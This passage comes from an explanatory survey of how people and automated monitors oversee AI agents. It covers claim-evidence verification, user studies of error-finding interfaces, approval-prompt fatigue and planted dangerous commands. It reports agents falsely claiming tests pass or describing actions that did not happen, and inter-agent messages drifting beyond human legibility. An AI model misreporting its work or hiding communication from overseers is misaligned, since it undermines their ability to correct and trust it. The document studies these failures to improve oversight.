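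Yang and colleagues built a more careful check, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the preceding records and looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It flagged 87% of the claims that their annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were right. With only a prompt to find unfaithful claims, the same underlying model flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right.

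A different approach is to have the agent cite its evidence as it writes. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model attaches a record to every sentence of its answer. The record identifies the tool call and the relevant part of its result, and shows whether the sentence quotes, condenses or infers from that evidence. A verifier checks that the tool call exists, that the evidence is authentic and that it supports the sentence. During training, one failed check reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero.

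Yu and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,550 questions about images. It answered 78% correctly, compared with 71% for the same base model trained to use tools without citations, and it made 30% fewer tool calls. They did not test it on coding agents. Citations also can't supply evidence that the agent never collected. The shop's refund agent could cite the timeout as evidence that the first refund had failed, and the citation would be authentic, but the customer would still have received $80.

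Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. "I edited the billing function" needs a link to the edit, but "the bug is fixed" needs a link to the check that verified the fix. An interface could mark every outcome claim that has no such check in the log. For "All tests pass", it would look for a test run after the last edit. This would catch the false claim in the table above, but not the agent that tested its changes and then pushed them to the wrong repository.

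### Messages between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent may treat another's report as instructions before a person sees it. *Soei* (2026) extends links between claims and evidence to teams of coding agents, with a chained log similar to those used to detect tampering. But a person who follows a link to a message still has to understand the message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures that concern safety researchers.

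Messages between agents could become hard to read if training rewards a team's results and nothing rewards keeping the messages readable. The closest evidence comes from reasoning text. Davies and Bearman cite research in which leading models departed from standard English and used words in ways that people found unnatural. OpenAI's report on misaligned activity by its agents includes "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from subagents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Young describes an earlier case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for results without first being shown examples of good reasoning. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

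Operators could track this with the scale Davies and Bearman propose for reasoning, which runs from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores after researchers calibrate it against human ratings. Operators could also have a model translate obscure messages, but a fluent translation can be wrong, so the log should keep the original next to it.

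## How well people find errors in a finished run

People who give an agent a task often do something else until it finishes, then judge the result from the records. When Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with code, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects. When researchers compared several ways of displaying finished runs of web agents that look up answers, people dealt correctly with 39% to 68% of the wrong answers, depending on the display and the tasks.

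### The Magentic-UI trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype whose agent can browse the web, run code and work with files.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with two halves. The left half is text, starting with the plan, a list of steps that the user can edit before the agent begins. Under each step, the agent describes every action it takes. When a step is finished, the interface folds its actions into a short summary, which the user can open again. The right half shows the agent's browser, live or as stored screenshots, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The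 agent finishes by writing an answer.

A reader can start with the agent's answer and work down through summaries and individual actions to the screenshots. Most of the text is the agent's own account, so the reader doesn't see independent evidence until they reach the screenshots.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in:

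- 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to a restaurant's online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

These figures don't measure how often people missed errors, because some participants noticed an error but could not fix it. Participants could also edit the plan or take over the browser, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

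The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants realized this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or the highest price, so no single choice by the agent would have been right for everyone.

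Participants did not always correct the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or investigated only if something in it seemed wrong. This works poorly when the agent has estimated a ticket price, because the estimate looks the same as a real price.

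Participants also found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shorter displays.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a cited text that explained the answer and linked names and actions to screenshots. The third was a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a train search covering only Fridays. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

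Participants judged whether each answer was right, or could say they had too little information. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and the full Magentic-UI trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
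| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence, because each display came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. One wrong answer shown with the flowchart listed hikes in Yellowstone but included one unsuitable trail and left out three suitable ones. One wrong answer shown with a requirements list named five gyms near a museum when only two qualified. The gyms may have been easier to check than the hikes. The scoring also differed, because "too little information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

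### Why a reasonable process misled readers

Six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that he or she could have followed a similar process.

A good run and a bad run can have the same outline. A sensible agent looking for hikes that parents recommend would search a review site, open the page for each trail, read the reviews and compare ratings. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the reviews carefully or counted a reviewer who never mentioned having children. An outline seldom reveals that the agent carried out a step badly, though it can reveal that a step is missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that nothing in the flowchart checked whether reviewers had children.

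Supporting evidence can mislead people for a similar reason. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open every screenshot when several supported the same point.

Hiding the process didn't solve this, because participants needed it to make sense of the evidence. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the requirements list, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using citations. On average, they liked the list best and the Magentic-UI trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

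### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the Magentic-UI trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking one scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

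Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The table gives each difference as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

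| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

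The intervals are so wide that the new interface could have made people's judgments moderately worse or much better. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That result is based on 22 judgments, which the calculation treats as independent although some came from the same person.

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24 (54%). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. Participants rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

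The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, participants' average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence gave some warning of a mistake. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence no longer gave that warning.

One likely cause is the green ticks. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a tick that looked like the result of an inspection could simply repeat the agent's false claim that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal, for example, that the agent had added up the wrong ticket prices.

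The study may have understated the benefits of the new interface. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

### HANSEL and the pages behind an answer

HANSEL, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, lets people inspect the web pages themselves instead of a description of them. In the 96 web runs that informed its design, only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages (2.2 of 5.2 per run) contained evidence for the answer. Evidence included facts on a page and the search terms, filters and sorting that led the agent to them.

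HANSEL prepares a finished run in three stages:

1. It groups consecutive steps at the same web address into one page visit.
2. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. It selects the pages needed to trace how the agent reached the answer, and copies the exact text or setting that matters on each. Its instructions tell it to leave out failed attempts, blocked pages and abandoned plans.
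3. HANSEL opens each selected page in a built-in browser and replays the agent's clicks, typing, scrolling and filter choices. It then highlights the copied text in red.

An ordinary source link often opens a page without the agent's search settings. With HANSEL, a user checking an agent's answer about the cheapest student apartment in Detroit sees the rental site with the student filter on and the results sorted by price. If the agent searched neighbouring Highland Park by mistake, the user can see the wrong location, change it and get new results with the other settings intact.

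The pages are live, so they may have changed since the run. Live pages help a user check whether an answer is true now, but a stored page state is better for finding out what the agent saw. Replaying clicks could also be risky if one of them placed an order.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's selections with the pages that two people had marked by hand as necessary. The model selected 227 pages, and the annotators marked 211. About 45 of the model's pages were not among those the annotators marked, and it missed about 29 that were, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 86%. It also sometimes presented the agent's reasoning as text from a page, where no user could have found it.

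They then tested HANSEL with 14 people recruited through a university, eight of whom had never used an agent mode. Each person checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary chat interface with source links. Both interfaces included the full list of steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so when an answer was wrong, they had to find the error and fix it.

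| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Participants saved a statistically significant amount of time and reported less effort. The difference in accuracy was not significant. For wrong answers, 19 of 28 submissions were correct, compared with 17.

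Screen recordings help explain the saving. With the ordinary interface, participants kept moving between the agent's answer and an outside browser, and often repeated the agent's searches by hand. They finished 2 of 42 successful checks without leaving the interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

The higher confidence is a concern too. Some participants used the selected pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were right.

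### What neither design can show

The requirements list is better for showing that the agent made a choice on the user's behalf, such as assuming that a family lives out of state, while HANSEL is better for showing a wrong location or a missing filter, because the user sees the setting itself instead of a tick beside it. Most of the wrong answers in HANSEL's study were of this kind, with two errors in sorting or filtering and two in judging what was on a page. The studies can't show which design helps users catch more errors, because they used different tasks, participants and definitions of success.

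Both designs start from what the agent did, so neither can show a better source that the agent never opened. In the third Microsoft study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." For example, if the agent compared three funds and missed a cheaper fourth, all the evidence about the three could still be accurate.

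HANSEL can partly remedy this. Its live pages let a user scroll to a section the agent skipped, which would help with the tuna recipes. An empty set of pages should also make a user suspicious. In one run, the agent used what it called domain knowledge to name the bar closest to a museum and didn't rely on any page it had visited, so HANSEL would have had no evidence to display.

HANSEL deliberately leaves out abandoned plans, which keeps the display short but hides options the agent considered and dropped. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a long research run as a tree, with branches for directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the agent's stated reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with the tree and another with an ordinary chat log. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each contained about 22 postponed and 6 rejected options.

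The chat log contained the same kinds of options, but participants often failed to notice them. They rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.8 with the log. These ratings don't show that participants found more errors with the tree, and the Microsoft results give reason to be wary of people's own sense of how well they have checked. The tree also contains only options that the agent recorded, so a user may still need to search independently for options the agent never considered.

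### Choosing the level of detail

A complete list of actions is too long to read, but a short summary can hide the step that went wrong. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted an overview from which they could open the details. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying models' reasoning, likewise starts with the main phases and lets the reader open summaries and then the original text. Its designers dropped a diagram of linked boxes after most test readers preferred a plain sequence, which is consistent with the flowchart's poor results.

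Showing a run at several levels of detail makes facts easier to find. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows the same run as an activity feed, a timeline, a debugging log and a record of commands. Eight people answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. But they were given the questions, while an overseer looking for an error has to work out what to ask.

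The overview therefore needs to point to decisions worth questioning. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, automate part of this for software projects. Ordinary software groups the evidence in a log by activity and links related activities. A language model then uses this structure to list decisions the user should verify, each with its evidence. For example, the agent might have dropped incomplete records from a dataset, which can change the population an analysis describes. Across eight models, this method generally identified important decisions and their evidence better than giving the model the original material did. The benchmark measures how well models choose what to show, so it is still unknown whether users then catch more errors.

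For a web agent, a sensible overview would probably show the answer, the agent's assumptions and the settings behind each important result, with the original page one click away. It should also show the final state of anything the agent changed, such as a shopping cart. A tick should appear only where something other than the agent's account supports it, and requirements that nobody has checked should look different from the rest.

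The length of a run could also help people decide which runs to check closely, though a long run is not necessarily wrong. When Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 643 web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed runs took a median of 237.

### When checking costs more than doing the task

Participants in the study of three summaries also estimated how long each task would take them by hand. For tasks shown with the requirements list, they estimated an average of 7.1 minutes, but checking the answer took 8.7. With the flowchart or the citations, checking took about a minute less than the estimates. The checking times include thinking aloud and typing a response, so ordinary checking might be quicker, but delegation saved these people little time if they checked properly.

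*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about delegating research to agents, explains why checking can take so much work. Someone who does a statistical analysis learns along the way why each choice makes sense. A checker has to reconstruct those choices from the result, and needs the same statistical knowledge to judge them. Checking is much easier when the result alone shows whether it is right, as with the number of items in a cart.

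*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula. If a worker delegates a task, checks the result and redoes the task whenever the check reveals an error, the expected cost is:

*C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ + (1 − *p*) × *φ* × *C*w

*C*ₐ is the effort of using the agent, *C*ᵥ the effort of checking, *p* the probability that the agent is right, *φ* the chance that checking reveals an error, and *C*w the effort of doing the task by hand. Delegating the task and checking the result saves effort only if this total is less than *C*w.

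Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand and 1 minute to delegate, the agent is right 75% of the time, and checking reveals 54% of errors, as in the third Microsoft study. Redoing the task by hand when checking reveals an error then adds an average of 0.25 × 0.54 × 10 = 1.35 minutes. Delegating saves time only if checking takes less than 7.65 minutes.

The formula counts only the worker's effort. In this example, 11.5% of tasks would still end with an unnoticed error, which may be acceptable for a list of recipes but not for a payment. The paper's model also predicts that small changes in a worker's or an agent's ability can abruptly change behaviour. For example, a worker who used to check every result could stop checking altogether if the agent became slightly better.

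## How well people catch errors while the agent is running

Someone who reviews a finished run may discover that the agent emailed the wrong customer, but by then the email has gone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing irreversible actions, such as payments or changes to live databases, after they happen is not enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Live supervision gives the overseer a chance to stop an action before it takes effect. But Zhu and Cai point out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible step has notified the person without giving them control.

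Watching an agent while it works takes up the time that delegating was supposed to save. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what a check during a run needs: a limit on what the agent may do alone, a checkpoint placed according to risk, an independent basis for the person's judgment, and the power to stop the action. A stop button is easy to build, but giving someone an independent basis for judgment in the few seconds before they answer is much harder.

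### Watching automation that usually works

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarizes it, an operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline as the system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how automation affects attention in two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulator. Participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had a constant reliability noticed far fewer of its misses than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people did it well, and the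 pattern of reliability made no difference.

Researchers call this automation complacency. It is probably a serious problem when overseeing agents, because people usually delegate a task so they can do something else. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An overseer can show both, not looking at most of an agent's actions and then deferring to the agent on the few they check.

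### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Dark patterns are designs that manipulate the people who use a page, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

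Averaged across the 16 tasks in Tang and colleagues' study, people avoided 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Their figures show that avoidance improved with supervision in 10 tasks, declined in two, and did not change in four, where everyone avoided the pattern both times. However, Tang and colleagues write that it improved in 14.

Part of that gain came from Operator. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows the two groups of patterns separately.

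| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of these five, where Operator had asked | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11, which Operator had avoided | 90% | 98% |

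The person's judgment therefore mattered most in the five tasks where the agent was unwilling to decide, and the dark pattern still succeeded almost half the time in those tasks. Each percentage for a single pattern is based on only about 11 people.

Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it. Many ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. These stops counted as avoidance, but the avoidance rates don't show how often people stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

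Participants also reported noticing manipulation less often when they supervised the agent. They noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing something when the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took their attention away from the page.

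### Preventing problems and catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a live web environment, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between the person and the agent and how closely they involved the person.

The strategy affected how often users encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening when one occurred did not improve as much.

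These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 20 of 100 runs and the user stops half of them, so 10 cause damage. If agreeing on a plan reduces the harmful runs to 10 and the user still stops half, 5 cause damage. The user is safer but no better at catching errors, so a company that wants to evaluate its overseers needs to measure both the number of harmful runs and the share that users stop.

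Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that users needed both the means to intervene and the ability to recognize, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision should aim to bring critical decisions to people's attention in time, rather than to involve people as much as possible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in how much people trusted the agent.

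### What happens at an approval prompt

An approval prompt draws attention to a decision by pausing the agent until someone answers. With a coding agent, the process is roughly this:

1. The harness compares the model's tool call with its rules. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent read and search files without asking, and users can add rules that allow other calls.
2. If the rules require approval, the harness holds the call and shows the person a prompt.
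3. The person approves the call, rejects it, or approves it and tells the harness not to ask about similar calls again.
4. The harness runs the call or tells the model about the refusal, and the model can then try something else.

Products differ in what they show the person at the third step. Osaurus' *Computer Use*, the documentation for a desktop agent, describes a card showing the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it will type. When a computer-use agent built with Microsoft's tools asks for human review, the reviewer gets an email with the question and details about the agent, the tool and the conversation. The reviewer can reply from the email or open a map of the agent's activity.

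A card like the one from Osaurus is good for catching a message to the wrong person. It is less useful if the agent's description of an action doesn't match what happens on the page. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three existing agents and found that this mismatch was the most frequent error. In one case, the list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A prompt before a booking should therefore show both the date on the form and the date the agent reports.

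Showing people the agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that the displayed reasoning was useful only when people could keep up with it and understand it. How closely they supervised also depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had.

### How often people approve

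Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Neither number shows that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires planting one and seeing whether they approve it.

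Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid professional testers would catch a dangerous command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers caught it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

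The result may exaggerate how careless developers are with their own work, because the testers had no project or customer data to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the measured catch rate was only 13.6%, so these factors must have lowered it a great deal if the real rate is acceptable.

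Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic treats this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just because they have thought of something better. Whatever the reason, people change the agent's course much more often when reviewing a plan, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that plans help mainly by preventing problems.

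Many users stop answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow, for example, any Python script, which is almost the same as allowing any command. So adding more prompts can lead people to review fewer actions.

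### A game with one threat in every three commands

People missed about a third of the threatening commands in a browser game by Alex Wauters, who published the results on scalex.dev in August 2026 as *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, and others are threats, such as one that would expose the user's passwords. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

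The average player missed 33.7% of the threats. (By coincidence, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats.) Some kinds were much harder to spot than others.

| Type of command | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
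| Reading things outside the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other command, approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its text was visible in the history just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. A prompt that showed the script itself, instead of only its name, would at least put the evidence where people are looking.

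Caution also led players to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files.

The game is limited as evidence about real work. Its players volunteered, may have played more than once, and had nothing at stake. They were also under time pressure, and mistakes froze the game for a few seconds. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose toward the end, possibly because players got tired or rushed to finish before time ran out. Some of the answers are also debatable. For example, opening a shell settings file counted as a threat, but it is harmless for developers who keep no passwords there.

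The high share of threats probably made the game easier than ordinary work in one important way. Players knew to expect threats, and about one in three commands was one. Anthropic's testers got no warning and saw only one threat in a whole session, which they missed 86% of the time. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who sees a dangerous command once a month is more like the testers than the players.

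### Six agents fill an hour

Even a reviewer who never got tired would run out of time. If an agent asks for approval 60 times an hour and each answer takes 10 seconds, the reviewer spends 10 minutes of every hour on that agent, so six agents fill the hour. Ten seconds is not enough to open and read the script behind a command like `npm run analyze`. If prompts take 30 seconds on average, two agents fill the hour.

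Six agents would produce 360 prompts an hour. A reviewer who rejected 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, would spend the whole hour finding about 11 commands to reject.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this kind of review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, while the agent continues with the rest. This saves the agent's time but not the reviewer's. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, in which the system has to decide which agents need scrutiny and when to interrupt a person.

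### Scheduling checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues built a model of when to interrupt someone during a long task. In their preliminary study, seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even when they could take over at any time. When participants found a wrong result, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from there.

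The model calculates the expected time for each possible schedule of checks. If the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × (*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1))

*C* is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step *j*. *V*(*j*) is the lowest expected time for the rest of the task if everything up to *j* is right. The sum covers each step *m* where the first error could be. *D* is the time to look through the steps up to *m*, *F* is the time to explain the fix, and *R* is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. The program works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it chooses the next check that gives the lowest total time from there.

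For the shopping task in their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues assumed eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 8, the check after step 4 only adds time.

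Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds with a check only at the end and 228.9 seconds with the model's schedule, or 13.5% less. Almost all of the benefit came from early errors. The schedule cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Individual checks were also 38% quicker, since people had fewer steps to think about at once. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the extra checks.

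The saving would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The comparison also doesn't show that the model's schedule is better than a simple rule, such as always checking halfway. For an overseer, the most important limitation is that the model minimizes time, not missed errors. It assumes that a person who checks a step will recognize whether it is right, although participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

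### When the reviewer gets tired

If people become less attentive with each prompt, asking them about a harmless command takes up their time and also makes them less likely to catch a dangerous one later. A schedule that accounts for this would reserve prompts for the commands most likely to be dangerous.

Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also, based on Anthropic's figures, that a person catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the harness prompts the person about every command, the chance of catching the dangerous one is roughly 11%, the average of the two rates.

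Now suppose a filter lets half of the commands through without asking, so the person sees at most 50 prompts. The chance of catching the dangerous command rises to 17% if the filter always shows it to the person, and to about 15% if it does so 90% of the time. The filter improves the chance as long as it shows the person more than about 65% of dangerous commands, since 0.65 × 17% is about 11%, the chance without the filter.

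This assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline. Scheduling can also achieve little on its own. Even with a perfect filter, a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands when fresh will still miss the rest, so the prompts themselves have to become easier to judge.

### Preparing people for rare decisions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the damage lasts beyond a single session. People who delegate their work get less practice at gathering evidence and thinking critically, and people new to a task may never learn the skills needed to check an agent. The paper also warns that careless approvals today could shape how future agents behave, because developers can train models on people's interactions with agents.

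This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. None of the studies above measured whether overseers got worse over months. The short-term part of the argument has better support, from the 1993 flight simulator experiments and, with the reservations already given, from Anthropic's testers.

Claude Code's newer default shows how Bainbridge's irony could arise. An automated check handles most decisions, but after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. By then the user may not have looked at the agent for hours, and the first prompts they see concern work that has already run into trouble.

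*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that developers add friction at selected points to make people stop and think, and design displays that help users regain awareness of the situation. It also recommends that companies using agents train people to notice their own fatigue, rotate overseers, and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. Friction has to be rare to be useful, since many Claude Code users have already turned off prompts they found excessive.

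Practice with known errors may also help. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants recognized more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed, though they were reviewing finished code rather than watching an agent.

Tang and colleagues suggest changing the prompt itself to show which parts of a page the agent read, which options it considered and whether it noticed anything manipulative. Their participants also wanted the agent to stop when there were several reasonable choices, and one asked for the top three to choose from. Offering options gives the person a decision to make instead of inviting them to agree with the agent's choice.

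A prompt for someone returning after a long absence should first restore the context. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends summarizing the agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. After a series of blocked actions, a useful prompt would also list what the agent had tried, why the check had stopped it, and what could not be undone if the person approved.

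## How well automated monitors find errors

An automated monitor is a model or program that reads traces and flags suspected errors. One such monitor now answers most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Developers use monitors to judge whether a finished run succeeded, to find the step where a failed run went wrong, and to stop a harmful action before it runs. A monitor can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

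### From a trace to an alert

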